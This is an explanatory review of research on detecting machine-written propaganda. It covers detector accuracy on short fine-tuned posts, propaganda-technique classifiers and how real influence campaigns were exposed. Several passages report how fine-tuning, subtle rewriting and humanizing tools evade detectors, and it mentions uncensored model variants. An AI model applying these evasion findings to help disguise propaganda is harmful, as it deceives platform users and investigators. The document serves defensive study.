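The bots were probably easier to catch than a careful operation would be. They predate current models, and researchers had found them because they posted messages revealing that they used a language model. But a calculation suggests that fine-tuned models might be vulnerable in the same way. The trained classifier judged 71.6% of posts correctly with the fine-tuned GPT-4o. If a detector had that accuracy on both human and machine posts, and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 21 posts from one account would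 be right about 98% of the time.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since some people habitually write like the model. The investigator would also need a detector trained on the right model or a similar one. Dawkins and colleagues did not test whole accounts, so it is unknown how much pooling would help against fine-tuned models.

### Length, informality and fine-tuning

A short post in a target style can be hard to detect because it is short or informal, or because the model has been adapted to the style. The tests on Reddit and Telegram show the effect of length most clearly. The table gives AUROCs by post length.

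| Detector | Under 50 characters | 50 to 150 | Over 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.780 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial | 0.632 | 0.686 | 0.786 |
| Classifier trained on imitations | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.990 |

The post about the number 14 bus has 73 characters, so it falls in the middle column. Length matters a lot for detectors that aren't adapted to this kind of text, but much less for one that is. Short posts can be very easy to recognise when a chatbot writes in its usual style. GPTZero, for example, was 94.5% accurate on the original GPT-4o.

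Shorter posts may still explain part of GPTZero's fall after fine-tuning, since the average length of GPT-4o's posts dropped from about 210 characters to 150. But length can't explain much of the trained classifier's fall from 99.9% to 71.6%, because the comparable classifier in the table lost very little between the two longer groups.

Informality also makes posts harder to detect, separately from length. When models imitating Reddit and Telegram users had examples of each user's writing, the best classifier's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.953, and that of the classifier trained on MultiSocial fell from 0.747 to 0.656. The average length fell only from 143 to 130 characters, so most of the difference probably came from closer imitation of how people write in such discussions.

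Fine-tuning appears to have the largest effect on a detector trained for the task. If a detector's scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.953 corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%, well above the 71.6% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. This comparison is rough because the models, platforms and detectors all differed. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) found that detectors also lost accuracy on news articles after fine-tuning moved a model's style closer to human writing.

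Trokhymovych and colleagues left out fine-tuning partly because they thought it too expensive for widespread use. Fine-tuning a separate model for each of thousands of imitated users may be too expensive, but one model can serve for a whole platform, and the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues shows that fine-tuning one can cost less than a dollar.

### A partial retest in 2026

In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested detectors on short posts about natural disasters and accidents, where false reports could send rescuers to the wrong place. They generated the posts with another fine-tuned model, the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained to turn lists of facts into posts like those people write during emergencies.

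The test has 3,000 sets of four posts. Each set contains a human post, a copy in which a model corrected only the mistakes, a machine post with the same facts, and an emotional version of the machine post. The researchers counted the corrected copies as human.

Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and direct questions to small open-weight chatbots, tested in 14 combinations of method and language model, had AUROCs from 0.402 to 0.517. Most combinations rated the machine posts as slightly more human than the human ones. With thresholds chosen on posts about other disasters to give a 5% false-positive rate, none caught more than 3.6% of machine posts. OSM-Det did no better at its default setting, flagging 39.0% of machine posts and 37.8% of human ones.

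Zhou and Zhan then retrained the last step of OSM-Det on posts made in the same way about other disasters. Its AUROC rose from 0.521 to 0.817, and it caught 24% of machine posts at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is within the range from the 2025 experiment, where the trained classifier caught 13% to 40% of posts by models fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets.

But much of the improvement may have come from how the researchers prepared the data. When they compared only the original human posts with the factual machine posts, a program that used seven simple features, such as length, hashtags and links, had an AUROC of 0.784, while the retrained detector had 0.733. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.594 after the researchers removed most of those features and retrained it. The detector also gave different scores to the factual and emotional versions, although a machine had written both.

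In 7% of the test's sets, the corrected human post and the factual machine post were identical, so no detector could classify both correctly. The test was also not run with the original Qwen model, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from fine-tuning.

Zhou and Zhan's study therefore supports the 2025 result but does not replicate it. Neither study tested the strongest detectors of late 2026, such as Pangram 4.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Desai and colleagues found very low error rates for those detectors, but on texts that averaged 751 words. No published study appears to have tested these detectors on short posts from a privately fine-tuned model.

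### Detection after rewriting

Rewriting a finished text can also lower detectors' scores. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026), the median score from one commercial detector fell from 100% to 0% when a chatbot rewrote answers in the styles of named authors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports that commercial detectors rated the output of most rewriting tools as more likely human than machine.

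Both studies have important weaknesses. Ameen and colleagues used only one detector and didn't compare their results with those from ordinary rewrites, so something other than the authors' styles may explain them. They also didn't check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and the rewrites were about four times as long as the originals. The study of commercial tools had only 33 source texts, none of them typical social media posts, and relied on AI systems to validate its measure of factual changes.

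That measure suggests that a propagandist who needs a precise claim would have to check every rewritten text. Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Many of the changes affected quotation marks around sample phrases, which doesn't necessarily make a text false. Even with quoted phrases excluded, 10 of the tools altered a number or a name in at least 20% of the texts.

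Some detectors handle rewritten text better than others. The same study used an open-weight tool to rewrite machine-written versions of US government texts. Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to multiple-choice answers, separated these rewrites from the human originals with an AUROC of 0.864. Four other detectors, including Binoculars, scored between 0.65 and 0.69. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Jev caught 57% of the rewrites, although the researchers set this threshold on the test texts. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 24% of the human originals.

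### Defences based on style

Style representations are a possible defence because they need only a few examples of a model's writing, while the trained classifier in the 2025 experiment needed thousands. The style model by Rivera Soto and colleagues was trained on Reddit posts of 32 to 128 tokens, so its training at least included short, informal text. Given five examples, it scored 96 at finding text by one known language model, on a scale where guessing scores 50. When it searched for several language models at once, with five examples of each, it scored 93, compared with 83 for the best earlier style model.

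All the style models did worse as the share of paraphrased texts they had to detect rose, but their performance fell much less when the examples they were given also included paraphrased text. A defender would therefore benefit from collecting both original and paraphrased output from a model.

None of these tests used a model fine-tuned to imitate a community. This matters most for the version of the detector that works without examples, which relies on machine writing being less varied than human writing. Fine-tuning on posts by hundreds of people might make a model's style more varied and so weaken that assumption. The version that uses examples needs the model to have a recognisable style of its own, even if it doesn't sound like a chatbot. But if a model imitates a community well, five examples of its posts may also match many posts by real members.

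## Can software recognise propaganda itself, whoever wrote it?

Software can recognise openly propagandistic articles fairly well, including those written by a language model. It is much worse at finding the phrases that make a text propaganda, and it often misses subtle persuasion. Most systems look for techniques such as loaded language, so they flag some honest writing that uses those techniques and miss propaganda that doesn't.

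### Style does not reveal deceit

Detecting that a machine wrote a text doesn't show that the text is propaganda, because honest people also use language models. Schuster and colleagues tested whether the style of machine text shows that a model's user meant to deceive. They had Grover answer questions about CNN articles, added each answer to the end of its article and labelled it true or false. In other tests, they had GPT-2 extend New York Times articles or used a program to reverse statements in those articles. They trained a separate Grover classifier for each task.

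| What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human articles and articles ending in one sentence by GPT-2 | 95% |
| True answers by people and false answers by Grover | 83% |
| True answers by Grover and false answers by Grover | 71% |
| Human articles and copies with two statements reversed | 53% |

The classifier could find a single machine-written sentence in a human article, but it was much worse at telling whether a machine-written sentence was true. Its 71% accuracy on truth overstates its ability, because false answers tended to be longer. When the false answers had at most ten words, accuracy fell to 62%.

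A volunteer who did the true-or-false task without outside sources had an F1 of 0.68, while another who could look things up reached 0.84. Only one person was tested in each condition, but the result makes sense because judging whether a sentence is true usually requires facts that aren't in the text. However, fact-checking misses propaganda that uses only true statements.

### Lists of techniques

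Propaganda is defined by its purpose, which is hard to prove from a text. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) therefore recommends looking for propaganda techniques in the language. Scholars disagree about how many techniques there are. A 1939 list has seven, and Wikipedia listed 69 in 2019.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) sets out the 18 propaganda techniques that later research has mostly used. The table shows six of the most common, with invented examples.

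| Technique | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses strongly emotional words | "this disgraceful bus lane" |
| Name-calling | Gives the target a label that people hate or love | "the car-haters on the council" |
| Doubt | Questions someone's credibility | "Can we trust the council's figures?" |
| Appeal to fear | Makes people afraid of the alternative | "Without the lane, our town centre will die" |
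| Flag-waving | Appeals to pride in a nation or group | "True locals take the bus" |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem much bigger or smaller than it is | "the best thing ever to happen here" |

The researchers included only techniques that a reader can recognise from the text alone. They left out card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favour one side, because a reader would have to compare several sources to notice it. If the bus lane had slowed every other route, the accurate post about the number 14 bus would be card stacking, and a detector built on this list could not recognise it.

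Finding a propaganda technique in a text also doesn't prove that the text is propaganda. *Prta* (2020) describes a tool that measures how much of an article consists of flagged phrases. In coverage of gun control, it found that the BBC made heavy use of name-calling and casting doubt, while Fox News used more flag-waving and slogans.

### How researchers label propaganda

The Propaganda Techniques Corpus, which Da San Martino and colleagues published with their list, contains 451 news articles. Most come from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, labels propagandistic. Professional annotators marked 7,485 phrases and named the technique in each. Half are loaded language or name-calling, and only 15 are examples of the straw man, in which a writer refutes a distorted version of an opponent's argument.

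The researchers hired professional annotators because ordinary people in early trials rarely recognised propaganda that matched their own views. Even the professionals often disagreed about which phrases to mark. Before they discussed their choices, agreement was 0.30 for one pair and 0.34 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most disagreements arose because one annotator had missed a phrase that the other had marked.

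Labelling whole outlets takes much less work. QProp, a collection of about 51,000 articles, counts everything from a propagandistic outlet as propaganda and everything from a reliable one as ordinary news. But propaganda sites also publish neutral reports to seem credible, and respected outlets sometimes publish propaganda.

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, had three experts read a random sample of articles from QProp and kept 481 with agreed labels. The experts classified 28% of these as propaganda, although only 11% of the whole collection came from propagandistic outlets. If the sample was representative, outlet labels miss a lot of propaganda.

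### Articles, sentences and phrases

An article classifier gives a whole text one score. It works much like a trained origin detector, except that it learns from texts labelled as propaganda or not. A phrase classifier labels every token as one of the propaganda techniques or "none", so a moderator can see which words led to a flag.

Da San Martino and colleagues combined two levels of detail in one network built on BERT. It first estimates whether a sentence contains any propaganda, and turns this estimate into a weight:

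adjusted token scores = weight × token scores

If the weight is close to zero, the network flags nothing in that sentence. This reduces false alarms, but when the network wrongly gives a sentence a low weight, it also misses any propaganda phrases in it.

The scoring gives a program partial credit for flagging roughly the right words, but no credit if it names the wrong technique. Suppose an annotator marks "disgraceful", which has 11 characters, and the program names the right technique but flags "disgraceful bus lane", which has 20. Precision is 11/20 (0.55), recall is 11/11 (1), and F1 is 0.71.

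The network had an F1 of 0.61 for finding sentences that contain propaganda, compared with 0.39 for a program that flags every sentence. The network's F1 was 0.39 for finding the exact phrases, and 0.23 when it also had to name the technique.

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that separated finding propaganda phrases from naming the technique each one uses, and merged some rare techniques, leaving 14. The best of 44 teams scored 0.52 for finding phrases. When the organisers supplied the phrases, the best program scored 0.62 for naming the technique. It scored 0.77 for loaded language but 0.08 for a rare category that combines bandwagon appeals ("everyone else is doing it") with claims that hated groups support an idea. The organisers see such software as a way to teach readers about propaganda and warn that it can wrongly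 flag a text.

### Trained classifiers and chatbots

A chatbot can attempt the same task without special training. Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to find examples of six techniques in the corpus. GPT-4 did best of the three, but a trained classifier based on RoBERTa had a far higher F1 score.

| Technique | GPT-4, best prompt on average | Trained network from 2019 | RoBERTa classifier from 2020 |
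|---|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | 0.31 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Loaded language | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Doubt | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Flag-waving | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The last column makes the trained classifier look better than it was. Its scores match its results in the 2020 competition when the organisers had already marked the phrases and it only had to name the technique. GPT-4 and the 2019 network had to find the phrases as well, and GPT-4's average was slightly higher than the network's. The study therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 was behind the best trained classifier, or by how much.

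GPT-4 also flagged far too many phrases. With the simplest prompt, it found 53% of the exaggerations and minimisations, but only 4% of its flags for that technique matched an annotator's label. Jose and Greenstadt suggest that some of the other flags may have been right, which is plausible because individual annotators missed many phrases. All three chatbots date from early 2024 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

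### Is persuasion by a machine harder to detect?

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) compared how well chatbots detect persuasion in texts written by people and by language models. Persuasion is broader than propaganda because it includes honest argument. The human texts came from online news, posts on X by diplomats and government bodies, and a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's minds.

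Four models, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, produced new versions of each persuasive text in four ways:

- In open-ended generation, the model received a short factual summary of the text and wrote something persuasive from it.
- In an intensified rewrite, it made the original more persuasive.
- In a paraphrase, it changed the wording but kept the same level of persuasion.
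- In a subtle rewrite, it kept the content but made the persuasion less obvious.

The resulting collection, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts, of which 24,000 are in English and 41,000 are in German, French, Italian, Polish or Russian. The same four models then classified each text as persuasive or not, without any training examples. Each test also included an equal number of non-persuasive texts written by people.

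The table shows the average change in F1 compared with the human originals in English, and two detectors' actual scores on the news texts.

| Persuasive texts | Average change in F1 | GPT-4.1 Mini on news | Gemini 2.0 Flash on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | – | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Open-ended | +9.75% | 0.896 | 0.812 |
| Intensified rewrites | +5.33% | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Paraphrases | −0.67% | 0.701 | 0.754 |
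| Subtle rewrites | −20.42% | 0.403 | 0.652 |

The changes are percentages of the original score, not percentage points, and they are averages of very different results. On news, subtle rewriting cut GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 46% but Gemini's by only 14%. The pattern was the same in the other five languages, where GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell by 38% to 43%.

Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that models overdo the obvious signs of persuasion when asked to persuade. Their analysis of the English texts fits this explanation. Words such as "more" and "best" were more common in intensified rewrites than in the human originals, and open-ended texts contained more commands. Subtle rewrites contained "might" more often and had more plain statements.

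A detector can recognise the superlative and the command in "This is the best bus lane in the country, so support it today!" without knowing anything about the town. "The bus lane might make some journeys easier" contains neither, so a reader would need to know who wrote it, or what the writer left out, to see that it is part of an attempt to persuade.

The persuasive texts came from machines and the non-persuasive ones from people, so a detector could have raised its score by detecting chatbot style. But that would have helped with paraphrases and subtle rewrites too, and neither scored higher than the human originals. The models might also have removed the persuasion from the subtle rewrites instead of making it less obvious. Annotators checked 400 English texts across all four methods combined and accepted the persuasion in 97.7% of them, so this is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

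A program that called every text persuasive would have an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test, so the scores on the Reddit texts are less impressive than they look. None of the four detectors beat 0.67 on the human originals. The forum's non-persuasive comments are also attempts to change someone's mind, so the two groups may be hard for anyone to tell apart. The detectors are also older or smaller than the best models of late 2026.

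### Propaganda on request

Jose and colleagues studied text closer to propaganda in the usual sense. They took the main claims of 1,000 news articles and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write both propaganda and neutral articles about them. They then ran the generated articles through an article classifier they had built by fine-tuning RoBERTa on human-written news.

| Model | Propaganda classified as propaganda | Neutral articles classified as propaganda |
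|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

Some of the flags on neutral articles may have been right, because a calmly written article can still argue a propagandist's claim. If they were all wrong, the classifier would be of little use for searching a large platform. Suppose 1% of one million articles were propaganda. At the rates for Llama, the classifier would correctly flag 7,700 articles and wrongly flag 142,560, so about 5% of its flags would be right.

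A second set of classifiers looked for techniques by sentence instead of by exact phrase, which raised the average F1 from 0.30 to 0.82. According to these classifiers, GPT-4o's propaganda used flag-waving three times as often as human propaganda and appeals to fear four times as often. This agrees with the finding that models overdo the obvious signs of propaganda.

But the classifiers often reacted to words without regard to context. When a report said that football fans had called a goalkeeper "useless", they flagged it as name-calling. They flagged a message about "praying for our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving. A news report that quotes propaganda to criticise it could therefore look like propaganda itself.

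### Training a model to write less propaganda

Jose and colleagues also tried to stop the models from producing propaganda. Telling GPT-4o in advance not to produce any made no difference, as the classifier still flagged 99% of its output. They then trained Llama further on pairs of articles with the same claim, one neutral and one propagandistic, using three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning makes the neutral articles more probable and ignores the propaganda.
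- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes each neutral article more probable relative to its propagandistic counterpart.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines both aims in one round of training.

| Further training | Output classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

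Two people checked 50 articles from the ORPO model. One judged 49 of them non-propaganda and the other judged all 50 non-propaganda, so the training had not merely fooled the classifier. This training could help a company that controls access to its model. But Llama is open-weight, so a propagandist could use the original version or fine-tune the new one to undo the change. Some commercial models, including o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already refused the request.

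### Old propaganda and new text

The classifiers in these experiments learned from news articles published several years earlier. The articles in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus date from 2017 to 2019, and one website supplied 36% of those from propagandistic outlets. A classifier may therefore learn that site's usual subjects and phrases along with the propaganda techniques.

The article classifier used by Jose and colleagues had 485 examples of propaganda, 350 of them from that corpus, and 359 examples of ordinary news, 346 of them from QProp. It could partly have learned to tell the two collections apart, and its F1 of 0.98 on test articles doesn't rule this out.

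Better evidence comes from 200 Llama articles that three experts labelled independently. The classifier's agreement with each expert was between 0.86 and 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that a classifier trained on older human propaganda can recognise new machine propaganda, at least when the propaganda is overt. It might still miss subtler propaganda.

A flag from such a classifier is therefore reasonable evidence that a text uses familiar techniques, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that the text isn't propaganda. The text may use techniques that the annotators never labelled, or its signs of propaganda may be less obvious, such as the vagueness and poor sourcing that *Exposing propaganda* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2024) found in articles from pro-Russian websites.

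These limits matter more as researchers study text written by AI. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), for example, examines political propaganda in 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments by AI agents on a social network built for them.

### Using generated propaganda to train detectors

Researchers can also generate new training examples, which is useful because human disinformation is slow to label and often disappears from the web. In *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, Huang and McKeown (2022) studied about 40 human-written articles with false claims. More than 55% mixed one or two false claims with accurate information, and about a third used propaganda techniques. Earlier generators such as Grover produced articles that were almost entirely false, so detectors trained on them learned from unrealistic examples.

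The PropaNews collection has 2,256 articles, half of them real. Each of the others is a real article in which a model replaced one important sentence with a false one, and online workers confirmed that the new sentence was inaccurate. In 30% of the altered articles the model also added loaded language, and in another 30% it added an invented statement by an authority.

The researchers trained two kinds of detector on PropaNews and on other generated collections, then tested them on human-written articles from the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes.

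| Detector and test | AUROC with best other generated collection | AUROC with PropaNews |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa on PolitiFact | 0.577 | 0.653 |
| Grover on PolitiFact | 0.528 | 0.604 |
| RoBERTa on Snopes | 0.484 | 0.530 |
| Grover on Snopes | 0.505 | 0.541 |

PropaNews improved every result by 3.6 to 7.7 percentage points, but the detectors remained poor. On Snopes they were only slightly better than guessing. The propaganda techniques accounted for part of the improvement. Without them, RoBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.653 to 0.618 on PolitiFact but hardly changed on Snopes.

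Generating more articles improved RoBERTa's performance on PolitiFact only until the collection was about five times its original size. Huang and McKeown attribute this limit to remaining differences between generated and human-written disinformation, including the small number of propaganda techniques their method could imitate.

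## What has given real campaigns away?

In the best-documented cases, careless operators gave investigators clearer evidence than any detector's score did. They published a model's comments on its own instructions, reused sentences across websites and had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors. Origin detectors have been more useful for finding unusual groups of posts and for estimating how common machine-written text is.

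### Instructions left in published articles

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets. The sites belonged to CopyCop, a network that spreads stories for the pro-Russian influence operation Storm-1516. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, an analyst team at the security company Recorded Future, had exposed the network in 2025. Because the sites were going offline, the researchers collected whatever articles they could still reach.

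The comparison set was 2,385 articles by human journalists from the Ouest-France newspaper group, covering similar subjects over the same 12 months, December 2024 to December 2025.

The researchers had a language model read every campaign article and look for leaks, meaning traces of the instructions or of the model's response to them. It found leaks in 238 articles, or 9%, and at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. There were three kinds:

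- Comments on the task, in 115 articles. One noted that the original article did not mention President Macron.
- Claimed identities, in 81 articles. The text presented its author as, for example, an expert with over 30 years of experience. Most of these were on one website.
- Stray English, in 42 articles. This ranged from whole summaries to phrases such as "But may be que".

These counts are approximate because nobody checked the model's findings against articles labelled by people. One example of stray English, an invitation to subscribe to the latest posts by email, looks like a standard notice that blog software adds, so a language model may not have written it.

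The most revealing leak was a checklist, printed above an article about the Jeffrey Epstein scandal, of how the model had followed ten instructions. Some were to rewrite an existing article in French, changing the wording but keeping the substance, and to remove references to other media. Others set a political line hostile to the French and Ukrainian leadership and favourable to Vladimir Putin. Another was to draw attention to France's economic problems if the original mentioned them. According to the checklist, the original did not, but the model added some economic criticism anyway.

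The checklist is unusually strong evidence because it shows directly how and why the article was made, whereas detectors can only infer this from the wording. But the full list appeared in only one article. Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators applied fixed instructions throughout the campaign. The comments in other articles support this conclusion but don't prove that all ten points were the same in every article.

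Even rare leaks can expose a website that publishes a lot. If each article had an independent 9% chance of containing a leak, a site with 25 articles, the median in this collection, would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one. Only 60% of the sites actually had one, partly because the leaks were concentrated on certain sites. The other 34 sites had no leaks but belonged to the same campaign, so a site without leaks may still be full of machine-written articles.

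### Repeated sentences and missing quotations

The researchers also measured whether the campaign's articles differed from the newspapers' in ways that the checklist would predict.

| Measure | Newspaper articles | Campaign articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share more than half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | 10% |
| Quotation score | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Subjectivity | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Objectivity | 0.74 | 0.55 |

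The quotation score is the number of sentences with a quotation divided by the number of all sentences. At these averages, an article of 14 sentences would have four or five with a quotation in the newspapers but only one or two in the campaign. The objectivity score compares two kinds of words:

objectivity = O / (O + S)

Here O mainly counts names, numbers and dates, and S counts evaluative words and first-person words such as "our". A text with an O of 11 and an S of 9 would score 0.55. The campaign's articles were also more negative, and one of the researchers' programs measured an increase in negativity towards the end.

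The repeated sentences are surprising because Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to end the copying that had exposed earlier campaigns. CopyCop's operators still reused text, even though their models could have reworded all of it. The repetition doesn't show that a machine wrote the articles, since people copy too, but it can help investigators connect supposedly independent websites.

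The link between the checklist and the quotation score is weaker. An instruction to leave out other media would remove some quotations, but newspapers mostly quote officials, witnesses and experts, whom the instruction did not cover.

A larger problem is that the two collections differ in more than who wrote them. The human-written articles are ordinary journalism, while the presumably machine-written ones are propaganda from a different kind of site. Any of these differences could explain the missing quotations. According to Icard and colleagues, only 35% of the pro-Russian articles that Faye and colleagues studied had adequate sources, compared with 80% of mainstream ones. Thin sourcing may therefore be common in this kind of propaganda, whoever writes it. To separate the causes, researchers would need ordinary news written by the same language model and propaganda written by people, all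 on the same subjects.

### Which model wrote the articles?

Insikt Group had concluded that the campaign ran its own "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Icard and colleagues tested this with RAIDAR, which relies on the fact that models tend to change machine-written text less than human text when rewriting it. If a Llama model wrote the campaign's articles, it should change them less than it changes the newspapers' articles.

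They had seven models rewrite every article in response to each of seven prompts. Three were the Llama models that Insikt Group considered most likely, including two that other developers had altered so that they wouldn't refuse requests. The other four were models that nobody suspected.

| Rewriting model | Articles that it changed less |
|---|---|
| The three Llama 3 models | Campaign |
| Mistral, and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral | Campaign |
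| Qwen2 | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 | Newspaper |

The result fits Insikt Group's conclusion, but the difference was largest for Mistral, which was not on its list. The operators may have used both families of models, or only one, because similar models will leave the same sentences unchanged. The test can therefore point to a group of similar models but can't easily distinguish between them. A model the researchers didn't try might fit even better.

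The differences between the collections could also affect the test. For instance, newspaper articles contain many more quotations, and some models may reword quotations more freely than others.

Whether an article came from the campaign or a newspaper accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much the models changed it. That difference is clear across 5,000 articles but too small to help judge a single article. The test also took a lot of computing, about 668 hours on powerful graphics processors for the seven models.

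### A request for an interview

Other operations have drawn attention by contacting real people. In April 2026, a vice president of the advocacy group Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted a comment for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The questions were loaded, the reporter offered only a written interview, and searches found no one by that name connected with the site, according to Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026).

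No one used a detector until then. Tom's Hardware reports that the site had published 94 articles since late December and that a scan classified 69% of them as entirely machine-written. The site's software also sent interview requests under invented names.

The scan supported the suspicion that the reporters weren't real, but no analysis of the articles could show who was paying for the site. Model Republic inferred from links to a consulting firm that the money came from a political fund it describes as OpenAI's.

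### What a model provider can see

The company that runs a chatbot can examine what its customers asked for, including texts they never published, and look for accounts used for the same project. Nobody outside the company can get this evidence. OpenAI used such evidence in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, its report of 8 October 2026 on a Russian operation and an Iranian one.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators wanted to save work and that this "helped get them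 caught".

The reports described an organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that it publicly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist. The operators discussed wages, hiring and firing in their reports, and Johnson writes that this led OpenAI to conclude that they probably controlled the center.

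The center's staff, real people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced most of its material. An origin detector would have correctly attributed that material to people, but that wouldn't have revealed that the center was a front.

The Iranian operators, by contrast, used ChatGPT to help produce the propaganda itself. They used it to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write emails offering the articles to editors under seven false names. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Linvill thought a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

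Providers can also see practical preparations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The same accounts asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically, and for help with work reports. Someone who saw only the finished posts could not have seen these requests.

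But a provider sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators increasingly combine models from several companies, and describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. If Insikt Group is right that CopyCop ran Llama on its own computers, no provider had a record of its prompts. Outsiders also can't check most of a provider's conclusions, because the conversations behind them are private.

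### How far did the operations reach?

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's content spreads beyond its own accounts. Most operations the company tracks score 1 or 2. For example, OpenAI gave a 1 to a China-linked network whose posts stayed on one platform. The table compares this network with the operations in the October report.

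| Activity | Evidence of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked posts about technology and tariffs | Little or no engagement on one platform | 1 |
| Iranian comments on social media | Little engagement | 2 |
| Iranian articles under false names | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian operation in Latin America | Press coverage and a politician's response | 5 |

The 5, OpenAI's first rating at that level, rests largely on an incident in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera, whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's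 admirers from entering the country.

The press coverage shows that the event caused a reaction, but the claim that a Russian email caused the event comes from the operators. They had reason to impress their superiors, and OpenAI found that they took credit for other events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes the company's warning that such claims "cannot be taken at face value". The evidence is better for two fake audio clips, one of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians and one about water supplies in Bolivia. The second led the Bolivian government to issue a denial.

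The Iranian rating should also be read with caution. At least one article appeared in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without review. Edited outlets did publish others, and NPR cites a report that the British-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21. But readers seldom commented on the articles or shared them.

In *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), OpenAI revised its view of a Russian operation's reach. It had previously rated the operation 3, partly because of the operation's partnerships with media outlets, but those partnerships were probably fictional.

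Even an accurate rating measures exposure, not persuasion. The company also found, across 30 operations, that those placing stories in real media tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. The Russian center fits this pattern better than the International Burke Institute, a similar front that OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described in August. The institute relied on copied academic work and reached only small audiences.

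### Finding a campaign among many posts

Researchers without a provider's records can look for unusual patterns across many accounts. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compared campaigns from several continents and found that they behaved in very similar ways. The study attributes this to the workers' motives. People paid to post have little reason to invent a distinct personality for each account, and their employer needs all the accounts to spread the same message. A language model makes it easier to vary the wording and personalities, but the accounts still share that message.

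Dawkins and colleagues therefore recommend combining the text of posts with account details, such as names, photographs and posting frequency, and with information about which accounts act together.

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, used origin detection as one part of such a system:

1. A detector gives each message a score for how likely it is that a machine wrote it.
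2. A program combines the scores in three ways: by user, by period and by topic.
3. An investigator looks for groups in which machine-written messages are unusually common.

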